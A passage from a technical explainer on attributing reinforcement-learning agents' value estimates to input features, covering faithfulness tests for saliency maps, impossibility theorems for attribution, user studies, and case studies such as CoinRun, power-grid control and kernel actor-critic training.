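Continuous features raise a different difficulty, because a sensor reading with many decimal places may never occur twice. If the replay buffer contains only one state with the robot's exact battery charge, it must be the state being explained. When every feature's value is unique in this way, whichever feature becomes known first appears to determine the whole estimate, so each of the $n$ features receives exactly $1/n$ of the gap, even those irrelevant to the estimate.

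This would happen if one applied the sampled version of FastSVERL directly to such data. The version with two networks can do better because its first network may give similar outputs for similar readings, but the result then depends on how well that network generalises from sparse data. Beechey and Şimşek also suggest learning a model of the state distribution, which would supply matching states but would require training another network and add another source of error.

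## How can one test whether an attribution is faithful?

An attribution is faithful if it reflects what the model's output depends on. Comparing a fast approximation with exact Shapley values checks only the calculation, so researchers have also tested whether an attribution changes when the network's weights change, whether the features it ranks highest affect the output, and whether it helps people understand the agent. An attribution can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a map that marked every moving object might help people follow a game, but it would look the same for any network.

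### Randomising the weights

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed testing saliency maps for image classifiers by replacing the network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output layer. After each step, the tester computes a new map. If the map hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the network learned.

Huber and colleagues ran this test on DQN agents for Pac-Man, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders, using 1,000 states from each game. They compared five perturbation methods:

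| Method | How it alters the image | How it scores a region |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion Sensitivity | Covers a small square | Drop in the chosen action's value |
| Noise Sensitivity | Blurs a small patch, as Greydanus and colleagues did | Squared changes in all action values, added up |
| RISE | Covers the image with many random masks | Average action value, weighted towards masks that leave the region visible |
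| LIME | Blacks out random sets of image segments | Segment's weight in a simple model fitted to the results |
| SARFA | Covers or blurs a small circle | Effect on the chosen action relative to the others |

Most of the maps changed considerably, about as much as those of the best gradient methods in earlier tests on classifiers. The main exception was Noise Sensitivity, whose maps changed little when the output layer was randomized. Covering patches in black instead of blurring them made almost no difference. Scoring only the chosen action made the maps depend much more on the output layer, so the insensitivity came from summing over all actions.

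A short calculation suggests why. Let $\delta$ be the change that a blur causes in the last hidden layer, and $W$ the output weights for $m$ actions. The score is $\tfrac12\|W\delta\|^2$. If the weights are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tfrac12\|W\delta\|^2\big] = \tfrac12\,m\,\sigma^2\,\|\delta\|^2$$

On average, a random output layer therefore gives a map of how much the hidden layer changes. A trained layer can give a similar map if its many outputs together respond to most changes in the hidden layer. A critic has only one output, so its blur map does not sum over outputs, but Huber and colleagues did not test a separate critic.

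LIME's maps also seemed to change too little on one of the three similarity measures, which compares edges. LIME divides a given image into the same segments whatever the weights are, so the edges between segments stay in place even when the scores change. The problem may therefore be with the similarity measure rather than with LIME.

Passing this test is weak evidence. A map can depend on every weight in the network and still rank the wrong pixels first.

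### Uncovering the most important pixels

Input degradation tests check how an attribution map ranks pixels. One version hides the highest-ranked pixels first and measures how quickly the network's output falls. Huber and colleagues used the reverse, called insertion. They started with a completely altered screen and uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the image, starting with the highest-ranked. The score is the area under the curve of the network's output, so it is high if the output rises early.

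For a DQN agent, the result depends on which output the tester measures because, as Huber and colleagues point out, an action value also includes the value of the state. For the game character in the earlier example, health raises both action values equally, and only the obstacle affects left's lead over straight. Uncovering the two features in either order gives:

| Output measured | Uncovered first | Neither visible | One visible | Both visible |
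|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of turning left | Health | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| Value of turning left | Obstacle | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Left's lead over straight | Health | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Left's lead over straight | Obstacle | 0 | 2 | 2 |

An attribution map that ranks health first does better if the test measures the action's value, while a map that ranks the obstacle first does better if the test measures the action's lead over other actions. Both maps can be faithful, the first to the value estimate and the second to the agent's preference for that action.

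Huber and colleagues therefore ran the test separately for the chosen action's value, as a measure of the state value, and for its advantage. They divided each action value by its value on the complete screen, to limit the influence of unusual states. The mean scores with black as the covering colour were:

| Game and output | Occlusion | Noise | RISE | SARFA | Best LIME version | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
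| Pac-Man, action value | 3.08 | 0.66 | 1.01 | 0.83 | 2.83 | 0.53 |
| Pac-Man, advantage | 1.23 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 1.70 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Frostbite, action value | 5.65 | 0.58 | 2.40 | 1.53 | 5.12 | 0.51 |
| Frostbite, advantage | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.22 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Space Invaders, action value | 1.01 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Space Invaders, advantage | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
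| Breakout, action value | 3.16 | 3.04 | 3.39 | 1.97 | 7.48 | 2.13 |
| Breakout, advantage | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.07 |

SARFA had the highest advantage score in three of the four games, but it never came first for the action value, and in Breakout it did worse than a random order. The displayed game score helps to explain the difference, because it can help predict the return without favouring any action. The other methods' maps regularly marked it, but none of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues inspected did.

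These averages hide a lot of variation. The standard deviation for Occlusion in the first row is 3.2, slightly more than the mean.

### What the insertion score rewards

The ranking of methods changes if the test covers the screen with random noise instead of black. In Pac-Man, the action-value score for Occlusion with black squares falls from 3.08 to 0.54, below the 0.85 for a random order. Occlusion with grey squares scores 2.98 under noise but only 0.32 under black. A method's score therefore depends partly on how similar its substitute is to the test's, which is another case of the problem of unrealistic inputs.

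Scores above 1 are also suspicious, because a faithful ranking should bring the estimate towards its original value, not far beyond it. The test divides the action value on a partly covered screen by its value on the complete screen, so a score of about 3 suggests that partly covered screens often had much higher estimates than the complete one. States with estimates near zero can exaggerate this, because the test then divides by a small number.

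For a critic, the score can also penalize a correct attribution. If an enemy matters because it lowers the value estimate, uncovering it early lowers the curve and therefore the score. It would make more sense to measure how quickly the estimate approaches its original value from either direction.

Huber and colleagues also used the insertion test to choose each method's settings, so the scores measure how well the methods do after being tuned for that test. Their finding that state value and advantage need separate tests is more convincing than any overall ranking of the five methods.

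### Why a map can suggest a claim without supporting it

Even a faithful map shows only which parts of the input the value estimate is sensitive to. Researchers usually want to know what the agent has learned, which they must then infer.

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how often researchers test such inferences. They collected 46 claims that used saliency maps as evidence about game-playing agents, drawn from 11 papers in a set of 90. In all 46, researchers treated bright areas as the agent's focus, and in 40 they also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only 3 claims came with further experimental evidence.

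At least eight of the listed claims mention a critic or a value estimate, including the claims that the Space Invaders critic anticipates a reward, that the value stream in Enduro attends to the road, and that a Breakout agent bases its estimates on the displayed score. Only one of the eight had a follow-up test. Rupprecht and colleagues generated Seaquest screens with high action values and found that many showed very little oxygen, whichever action's value they maximised. They inferred that the agent had not learned when to surface, then watched it play and found that it died mainly from suffocation.

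Most claims based on an attribution map need a further test, because several explanations are consistent with the same map. If a critic's map highlights the displayed score, the critic may use the score to estimate how much of the game is left, or it may have memorised particular screens, with the score as part of the pattern. Blurring the score changes the value estimate in either case, so the map can't show which explanation is right. Resetting the score in the middle of a game might, because the estimate should move towards its usual early-game value if the critic uses the score to estimate the time left, but could change unpredictably if it has memorised screens.

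Atrey and colleagues recommend stating each claim so that such a test could disprove it. The claim should name the objects highlighted in the attribution map, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and the behaviour that should follow.

### Changing the game instead of the pixels

Atrey and colleagues tested three claims in this way, using agents trained with the actor-critic algorithm A2C on Breakout and Amidar. They ran the games in Toybox, a version that lets an experimenter move objects or change the score directly. Toybox then draws a normal screen, without blurred or blank patches. They compared gradient maps, blur maps and maps made by removing whole objects.

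In Breakout, the actor and critic saliency maps were bright around a tunnel in the bricks, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If it had learned this for tunnels in general, the bright area should follow the tunnel when it moves. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, and in another test they moved the ball and paddle as well. The tunnel became less bright when it moved left and brighter when it moved right. The map may still have been faithful on the original screen, but the general claim about tunnels was wrong. The difference could also be legitimate for the critic, because a tunnel on the other side may have a lower expected return if this agent is worse at hitting it.

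Amidar is a game similar to Pac-Man, in which the displayed score was often as bright as the player. Atrey and colleagues changed the score in four ways: resetting it to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replacing it with random numbers at similar intervals, fixing it, or making it count down from 3,000. They averaged 50 runs of up to 1,000 steps. The agent collected less reward under every change, by different amounts, but the score remained about as bright as before. For the object maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness was only 0.04 to 0.27. (Atrey and colleagues describe all but one of these correlations as insignificant, but their p-values are very small for three of the four. The relationship is weak rather than absent.)

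This result partly supports the maps. They correctly indicated that the agent depended on the score, since changing the score affected the agent's play. They didn't indicate how the agent used the score, or how much worse it would play when the score was wrong.

The third claim was that enemies become brighter on the maps as they approach the player, which would suggest that the agent had learned to avoid nearby enemies. Over 1,000 frames, the blur maps showed a modest relationship, with correlations between distance and brightness of −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies. When Atrey and colleagues intervened to move the enemies, the relationship largely disappeared and remained statistically significant for only one enemy. Something else that varied with distance during normal play probably caused most of the original correlation.

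The Amidar results don't separate the critic from the actor, so they are only indirect evidence about value estimates. But the same method would work for a critic. One could move an enemy closer, record how the value estimate changes, and compare that with the change expected from the attribution.

### Critics with the same attribution but opposite responses

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general limit on using an attribution to infer how the output would change if a feature changed slightly. The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the contributions add up to the output's difference from the baseline. It is linear if, when a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's contribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and Shapley values with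 marginal imputation meet both conditions.

A critic that observes only a vehicle's speed shows the problem. Speed runs from 0 to 1, the vehicle is travelling at 0.5, and the baseline is a standstill:

| Critic | Estimate at standstill | Estimate at 0.5 | Effect of going slightly faster | Contribution of speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | Estimate rises | +2 |
| B | 3 | 5 | Estimate falls | +2 |
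| C | 7 | 5 | Estimate rises | −2 |

Critic B is ordinary. Its estimate might rise to 6 at a speed of 0.4 and then fall, because moving is better than standing still but the vehicle is now going a little too fast. Completeness determines the contribution of speed using only the estimates at the two speeds, so the slope at the current speed does not affect it.

The theorem extends this to networks with many features. For any behaviour near the current state and any number, there is a network with that behaviour whose attribution for the feature is that number. The network must be flexible enough to represent piecewise-linear functions, and the baseline must include values of the feature that small changes to the current state don't reach. Typical neural-network critics meet the first condition, and a baseline drawn from the states an agent visits will usually meet the second.

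Suppose a rule uses the attribution to predict whether a critic's estimate would rise or fall. If the rule is guaranteed to recognise rising estimates at least 80% of the time, its guaranteed rate for recognising falling ones can be no higher than 20%. Ignoring the attribution and answering "rising" with a probability of 80% would do equally well.

The theorem concerns guarantees over all possible networks, and attributions may be more reliable for trained critics than in the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks, ten for each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. Integrated gradients and SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on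 tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. None of these networks was a critic, so it is still unknown how often the problem occurs for value estimates.

The theorem doesn't cover conditional imputation when features are correlated, because conditional imputation then isn't linear in this sense. It attributes 2.5 to the mine robot's lamp even when the network ignores the lamp. But conditional and marginal imputation are identical when speed is the only feature, so neither shows whether the vehicle should slow down.

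*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. For example, the mine robot's networks $10x_1$ and $10x_2$ make identical estimates in practice but use different features. A faithful ranking has to differ between them, so it can change when an engineer retrains the critic, even if the estimates stay the same.

### Asking the network directly, or asking a narrower question

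Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient reliably detects whether an estimate is sensitive to a sufficiently small change in a feature. For larger changes, they recommend running the model repeatedly with different values of the feature. Suppose the estimate can't change by more than the feature does, and we want to detect whether changing the feature by up to 0.05 can move the estimate by 0.01. By their formula, five random trials detect such an effect with a probability of at least $1 - 0.6^5$, or about 92%. They calculate that a similar guarantee for ten features changing together takes about 20,000 trials.

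An engineer rarely knows the steepest slope of a trained critic, so the exact guarantee may not apply. The altered states must also be possible, which rules out changing the cosine of a pendulum's angle without changing the sine. The procedure measures changes only in the critic's estimate, not in the actual return.

Defenders of attribution can reply that these methods were not designed to describe small changes. Beechey and colleagues write that Shapley values measure a feature's contribution to a chosen quantity, and reveal neither causal mechanisms nor the agent's internal reasoning. On this view, +2 is the right attribution for critics A and B, because both give an estimate 2 points higher at the vehicle's current speed than at a standstill. The theorem shows only that one can't tell from this attribution whether going faster would help.

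We think this reply is correct, but it limits what one can do with the attribution. In the dice game, the sign of an attribution showed which dice to re-roll, but for critic B, speed has a positive contribution even though the vehicle should slow down. Using an attribution to decide what to change therefore requires a separate test, such as evaluating the critic at a lower vehicle speed.

### Do attributions help people?

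Huber and colleagues warn that user studies alone may measure how convincing a map looks rather than how faithful it is. Comparisons with human attention have a similar limitation. *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues, 2019) compared its agents' built-in attention maps with records of where human players looked. The maps matched human gaze better than chance, but a good agent might rely on parts of the screen that people ignore.

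Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, showed people attributions of value estimates. Their 124 participants had no background in AI and watched an agent play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, they predicted which of four objects the agent would attack, and then saw its choice. One group got no explanation. A second saw bars that split each action value by reward type, a third saw saliency maps for those component values, and a fourth saw both.

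Afterwards, the participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored their descriptions:

| Comparison | p-value | Share of the variation in scores explained |
|---|---|---|
| Both explanations against neither | 0.005 | 12% |
| Reward bars against no reward bars | 0.012 | 5% |
| Saliency maps against no saliency maps | 0.086 | 2% |

The last column follows from the published F statistics. The effect of the saliency maps was small and not statistically significant at the 5% level. The scoring may also have favoured the reward bars, because participants earned credit for saying that the agent maximised its score, and the researchers had introduced the bars as predictions of future score.

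A more specific finding is harder to explain this way. Eight participants, all of whom had seen the reward bars, noticed that the agent's estimates included excessive penalties for damaging friendly units. These penalties were large even for actions that attacked enemies. The agent had learned with SARSA, a temporal-difference method that estimates the value of the policy used during training, including its random exploration. That policy sometimes attacked friendly units by accident, but the trained agent no longer explored. Its actions gave little sign of the problem, because it appeared to attack friendly units only when it had no alternative.

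The explanations didn't consistently help people predict the agent's next action. On three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations was the least accurate and the group with neither was the most accurate. Participants with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Anderson and colleagues conclude that too much information overwhelmed some of them.

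The chess study of SARFA, in which players solved more puzzles with the maps, tested explanations of a chosen move rather than of a value estimate. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) tested whether people could identify which of several goals an agent was pursuing. For every goal, the most common answer among people who saw SARFA maps was wrong. However, when the goal was to lose a life, people could identify it from the sign of the agent's predicted future rewards. Those predictions come from a value estimate, but they are not attributions to state features. A map of what affects one move may contain too little information about the agent's goal.

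## What have attributions of value estimates been used for?

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made an unusually thorough study of what a critic learned in CoinRun, a platform game in which the player runs and jumps past enemies, buzzsaws and lava to reach a coin. In *Understanding RL Vision*, they attributed an agent's value estimates to the objects on the screen and used the results to find errors in those estimates. They then edited the network to check that they had identified the objects correctly.

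### The CoinRun agent

The agent was trained with PPO for about two billion time steps. The game generates each level at random, so an agent that memorises a few routes will not do well. The network receives a single 64 × 64 colour image and has no memory, but two grey squares in a corner of the image show the player's speed. The actor and the critic share every layer except the last.

The only reward is for collecting the coin, and the discount factor is 0.999. If we count that reward as 1, the value estimate is the probability of success, reduced slightly for the time it takes. An agent that is certain to reach the coin in 50 steps has a value of about 0.95.

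### From hidden activations to objects

An attribution to pixels marks places on the screen without showing what the network detects there. Hilton and colleagues therefore attributed the estimate to the activations of the third of five convolutional layers. This layer has 32 channels, and each channel measures how strongly one learned pattern is present at each position in the image.

Let $a$ be all the activations of this layer and $F$ the rest of the network, so that the value estimate is $F(a)$. Integrated gradients, with zero activations as the baseline, give the contributions

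$$a \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha a)\,d\alpha$$

which add up to $F(a) - F(0)$. Hilton and colleagues chose this baseline because $F(0)$ was of the same order as the average estimate. But a real screen is unlikely to make every activation zero, so the path probably includes activations that the later layers never met in training. They also approximated the integral with 10 points, whereas Sundararajan and colleagues recommend at least 20.

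Hilton and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation to reduce 32 channels to a few recognisable features. This method looks for a small number of patterns that can be scaled and added together to reproduce a large table. Each row of their table held the contributions of the 32 channels at one position on one screen, across a few thousand screens. Suppose there were only three channels, and three of the rows were (4, 0, 2), (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 0). The first two rows are multiples of (2, 0, 1), so the patterns (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0) reproduce all three. The method can't handle negative numbers, so they put positive and negative contributions in separate rows.

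They then looked at the parts of the screen where each pattern was strongest and named the pattern by hand. One pattern responded to coins, another to buzzsaws, a third to enemies moving left, and a fourth to anything moving right, whether an enemy or the player. Factorising the contributions favours patterns that affect the critic's estimate, whereas factorising the activations can pick out patterns that are common on the screen but hardly affect it.

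Coins usually had positive contributions and enemies negative ones, but there were exceptions. On one screen, the buzzsaw feature had a positive contribution at one position and a negative one right beside it. Hilton and colleagues suspect that correlated features are the cause. For example, coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. If the estimate should rise by 2 percentage points there, a network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both options produce the same estimate, but the second makes the wall look harmful.

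### Failures and false detections

The trained agent fails about one level in 200. Hilton and colleagues went through some of these failures step by step and published three. In one, a moving enemy hid a buzzsaw from view. The agent, which can't remember earlier images, moved too far right in mid-air and hit the buzzsaw after it reappeared. In another, the platform the agent was going to land on moved below the bottom of the screen. In the third, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump, which made it step off a box and onto an enemy.

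The critic's attributions are useful for the first failure because the actor and critic share a hidden layer. If that layer doesn't detect the buzzsaw, neither can take it into account. The attributions are less useful for the third failure, because they can show that the network detected the enemy but not why the actor gave "down" a high probability. Chance often contributes too, since the agent samples its actions from the actor's probabilities.

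To find errors in the value estimates, Hilton and colleagues searched for time steps with an unusually high or low advantage estimate. They used generalised advantage estimation, which adds up the temporal-difference errors $\delta$ from the current step onwards and gives less weight to later ones:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^k\,\delta_{t+k}, \qquad \lambda = 0.95$$

An extreme temporal-difference error means either that something unexpected happened or that a value estimate was wrong. In one case, the estimate rose from 95% to 98% for a single step. With no reward, the error was 0.999 × 0.98 − 0.95 ≈ +0.03 when the estimate rose and 0.999 × 0.95 − 0.98 ≈ −0.03 when it fell back. The attributions showed that the network had mistaken a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. In another case, the estimate fell from 94% to 85% for one step because the network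 mistook the crouching player, dressed in grey-blue, for a buzzsaw.

Hilton and colleagues call these errors hallucinations. They were too brief to affect how the agent played, so someone studying only its behaviour would probably have missed them. Attributing the value estimate was the right method because the question was why the estimate was wrong.

However, the attributions were harder to interpret on such unusual screens. When the network mistook the player for a buzzsaw, most features had both positive and negative contributions. In these cases, some of the attribution often belongs to none of the named features. Hilton and colleagues say they have no good explanation for this.

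### Removing a feature from the network

If the network detects buzzsaws through the feature that Hilton and colleagues identified, removing that feature should make the agent run into buzzsaws and leave its other abilities intact. Let $d$ be the feature's pattern across the channels. At each position, the edit subtracts from the activations $a$ whatever lies in the direction of $d$:

$$a' = a - \frac{d \cdot a}{\|d\|^2}\,d$$

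For example, with $d = (2, 0, 1)$ and $a = (5, 3, 0)$, the edit subtracts (4, 0, 2) and leaves (1, 3, −2). Hilton and colleagues built this subtraction into the weights of the next layer. Each of their patterns consisted almost entirely of one channel, so the edit effectively disconnected that channel.

They tested each network on 10,000 levels and recorded what the agent had collided with when it failed:

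| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made buzzsaw failures about 34 times as common, and no other kind of failure increased. Removing the left-moving enemy feature made failures at those enemies about 29 times as common. Failures at right-moving enemies also rose, from 0.12% to 0.97%. Hilton and colleagues report no measurable effect on the agent's other abilities. They note that enemies can change direction. The agent may therefore have missed an enemy moving left and hit it after it turned, but the published rates don't show how often this happened.

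The last row shows the effect of complete blindness to buzzsaws. Making buzzsaws invisible raised the failure rate by 31.8 percentage points, while the edit raised it by 12.4, so the edit made the agent roughly 39% blind to them. Repeated editing made the agent at most about 50% blind without damaging its other abilities. The network must have other ways to detect buzzsaws, so the list of features was incomplete.

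These failure rates depend on the actor, since the critic never chooses an action. They confirm that the features detect the objects Hilton and colleagues named and that the agent's behaviour depends on them, but not that the contributions to the value estimate had the right size or sign. A direct test would compare the critic's output on the same screens before and after the edit. If a buzzsaw had been lowering the estimate, the edit should raise it.

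### Why varied levels matter

Hilton and colleagues easily found recognisable features only in the third layer. These features correspond to objects, whose layout CoinRun randomises. Earlier layers seemed to contain memorised colour combinations, and later ones mixtures of several objects. They therefore proposed a diversity hypothesis, which says that a network tends to develop recognisable features of a certain kind, such as objects, if and only if its training data vary enough in that respect.

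To test it, they trained two agents on each of seven fixed sets of levels. Two researchers rated whether each agent's eight features responded consistently to the same objects, and whether their contributions to the value estimate made sense. The table gives averages over both agents and, for the ratings, both researchers:

| Levels in training | Unseen levels completed | Features rated interpretable |
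|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

All the agents completed more than 99% of the levels they had trained on, so their scores on those levels did not show the difference. The ratings are much less precise than the completion rates. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The researchers could also partly guess from the value estimates how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the results illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

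The second rating criterion makes the result harder to interpret. The value estimate of the agent trained on 100 levels rose smoothly through each level, which suggests that the agent had memorised how many steps were left. The agent's features mostly responded to background objects, and the researchers counted contributions from such objects against a feature. But if the critic used the background to recognise its position in a memorised level, a faithful attribution should show that. The ratings may therefore have been low because the critic relied on irrelevant objects, not because the attribution method failed.

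### Does the agent want the coin?

Positive contributions from coins may not mean that the agent has learned to pursue them. In ordinary CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right of the level, so an agent that just runs to the end also collects it. When researchers later put the coin in random places, the published agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

They also examined a similar agent of their own. On the altered levels, the coin generally no longer contributed positively to the critic's value estimate, and in one recorded episode the estimate rose far more as the player approached the final wall than when the coin was visible. The altered levels came from a slightly different version of the game, without the grey squares that show speed, so the change in attribution may not be entirely due to the coin's position. The original attribution could still be correct for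 ordinary levels, where a coin is a reliable sign that success is near, but that wouldn't show that the agent is trying to reach the coin.

### Power grids

Engineers have applied Shapley values to agents that control physical systems, usually to explain a control decision. *Explainable AI in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Power System Emergency Control* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) applied DeepSHAP to agents that respond to emergencies in a power grid. Kim and colleagues cite this work as an example of identifying the features that most influence an agent's decisions. Attributions of a single action value would not show which features these are, because even the sign of a contribution can be misleading.

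Suppose an agent can disconnect some customers or wait. In normal conditions, the estimated values are −6 for disconnecting and −2 for waiting, so it waits. The grid's voltage then drops, and the estimates become −20 and −40. If the drop in voltage is the only difference from normal conditions, its contributions are:

| | Disconnect customers | Wait | Disconnect minus wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal estimate | −6 | −2 | −4 |
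| Contribution of low voltage | −14 | −38 | +24 |
| Current estimate | −20 | −40 | +20 |

Low voltage is the whole reason the agent disconnects customers, because it lowers the value of waiting much more than the value of disconnecting them. An engineer who saw only the first column, where low voltage contributes −14 to the value of the chosen action, might conclude that it counted against disconnecting. The −14 correctly explains why the agent expects a poor return even after acting.

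### Asking about a controller in ordinary language

TalkToAgent, the system by Kim and colleagues, lets an engineer type a question about a SAC agent that controls four water tanks, instead of choosing an explanation method. One language model, the coordinator, selects a method and its settings. Ordinary code runs the calculation, and a second language model describes the resulting charts. For questions that require a new simulation, such as what would happen if a simple on–off controller replaced the agent for 200 seconds, three more language models write, check and debug the code.

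To test the coordinator, Kim and colleagues wrote 90 questions and repeated the test ten times. GPT-4.1 chose the right type of explanation for 97.5% of the questions when its instructions included examples, and for 96.6% when they didn't. The smallest model they tried, GPT-4.1-nano, scored 88.7% and 85.0%. These scores measure whether the system selects the right method, not whether the explanation is faithful. They evaluated the explanations only by discussing examples. They also found an error in their SHAP code. Correcting it slightly changed one published example but not their conclusions. The engineer could not have noticed the error from the written answer produced before the correction.

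In one example, the engineer asks which state variable contributes most to the agent's decisions at one moment. The system reports that the error in tank 2's water level contributes +5.8 to the first pump's setting, and the error in tank 1's level contributes −1.35 to the second pump's setting. These attributions explain the agent's behaviour, because they are for the voltages the actor chooses. An attribution of the critic's estimate could have the opposite sign. The reward penalises the squared distance from each target level, so a large error in tank 2 should lower the expected return at any voltage, even if it makes the agent raise the voltage.

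When the engineer asks what the agent is trying to achieve in the long run, the system uses its simulation to answer that the agent first corrects tank 2 and then reduces both tanks' errors. The discount factor is 0.9 for each 20-second step, so a reward 200 seconds away counts for about 35% of its size, and "the long run" means minutes. Because the simulation doesn't use the critic, it can't reveal an error in the critic's estimate, such as the false coin in CoinRun.

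### Using a critic's attributions to train the actor

RSA2C, the algorithm in *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, does attribute a critic's state-value estimates, and it uses the attributions during training. Its critic is not a neural network. It stores a selection of past states and estimates the value of a new state from how similar it is to each of them:

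$$\hat v(s) = \sum_j w_j \prod_i k_i\big(s_i, s_i^{(j)}\big)$$

Here $w_j$ is a learned weight for stored state $s^{(j)}$, and $k_i$ measures similarity in feature $i$. This form makes it easy to treat a feature as unknown, because the algorithm doesn't have to build combined states and run the critic on each one. Suppose the only stored state has a weight of 10, and a new state's similarity to it is 0.8 in the first feature and 0.5 in the second. The estimate is 10 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 4. If the second feature is unknown and its average similarity over visited states is 0.3, marginal imputation gives 10 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 2.4.

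For conditional imputation, the algorithm gives more weight to visited states whose known features are similar to those of the current state. It therefore doesn't need exact matches, even for continuous sensor readings. The exact calculation for $n$ stored samples takes on the order of $n^3$ operations. An approximation with $q$ numbers per state takes about $q^2n + q^3$, so for 10,000 samples and $q = 100$ the work falls from about $10^{12}$ operations to about $10^8$. (The paper's introduction calls the marginal version "on-manifold" and the conditional version "off-manifold", but its formulas use these labels the usual way round.)

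The algorithm turns the attributions into weights on the features. These weights affect the actor's measure of similarity between states, as well as a second critic that estimates advantages for training the actor. Suppose two states differ by 0.5 in a single feature. With a weight of 1 on that feature, their squared distance is 0.25, and a common measure of similarity, $e^{-\text{distance}^2/2}$, gives 0.88. With a weight of 4, the squared distance is 1 and the similarity is 0.61, so the actor can more easily learn different actions for the two states. The value critic learns faster than the actor so that the attributions are reasonably stable before they affect the policy.

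The paper reports that RSA2C achieves better returns in three continuous-control tasks with a modest increase in running time, and that the conditional version remains stable when the states are disturbed. It also proves a bound on the learning error under such disturbances. The similarity-based critics could also affect the returns, so measuring how much the attributions help would require comparing RSA2C with the same algorithm using equal weights for all features.

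Value attributions may not always help the actor, because the features that predict the return are not necessarily the ones it needs. In the four-square grid, weights based only on an accurate critic's attributions would emphasise the $y$ coordinate, which the actor can ignore. In noughts and crosses between perfect players, such weights wouldn't identify any useful features. Attributions may help more in a control task such as Pendulum, where the angle and velocity of the pole matter for both predicting the return and choosing actions.

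Using attributions during training also affects how an engineer should interpret the final attributions. A feature may matter to the trained agent partly because an early attribution gave it more weight. In that case, the feature is important to this agent but not necessarily to the task.

### Attributing a learned representation

The same techniques work for outputs other than value estimates. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) presents an agent called Wayfarer, which learns reusable skills such as crossing a room or climbing down a ladder. One of its networks outputs several numbers that change slowly as the agent plays. The agent learns skills that raise or lower each number, and a separate network estimates the values of the skills and of ordinary actions.

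To see what the slowly changing numbers depend on, Lintunen and Machado use a method that Hilton published in 2024. It looks for a few directions in the input that account for most of the variation in the output across many screens. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the pixels and $\Gamma$ the average product of the output's gradient with itself, which records how sensitive the output is. The method looks for a projection $P$ that keeps at most $k$ directions and makes the following loss as small as possible:

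$$\text{Tr}\big((I - P)\,\Sigma\,(I - P)^\top\,\Gamma\big)$$

A direction therefore matters only if it varies and the output is sensitive to it. The delivery robot's estimate $4 + 6x_1 - 2x_2$ gives a simple illustration. Suppose that charge $x_1$ has a variance of 0.01, distance $x_2$ has a variance of 0.25, and the two are uncorrelated. If we may keep only one whole feature, dropping charge costs 0.01 × 6² = 0.36, while dropping distance costs 0.25 × 2² = 1. Distance matters more over the states the robot visits, although the estimate is three times as sensitive to charge. (The full method can also keep combinations of features.)

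In Freeway, the player crosses a road and can move only up or down. The maps showed that the slowest-changing output of a simpler version of the representation followed the two slowest cars, which the player can't control. A skill trained to change this output could therefore have been rewarded for the cars' movement. Lintunen and Machado's full agent also trains the representation to predict which action the agent took between two screens. With this addition, the output followed the player's vertical position instead.

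In Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player explores connected rooms, the maps marked keys, doors, skulls, laser gates and parts of the on-screen display. Lintunen and Machado suggest that changes in these objects indicate when the agent can move on to a new part of the game. The maps describe the network that defines the skills. To apply the method to Wayfarer's value estimates, one would calculate $\Gamma$ from the gradients of the network that estimates the skills' values.
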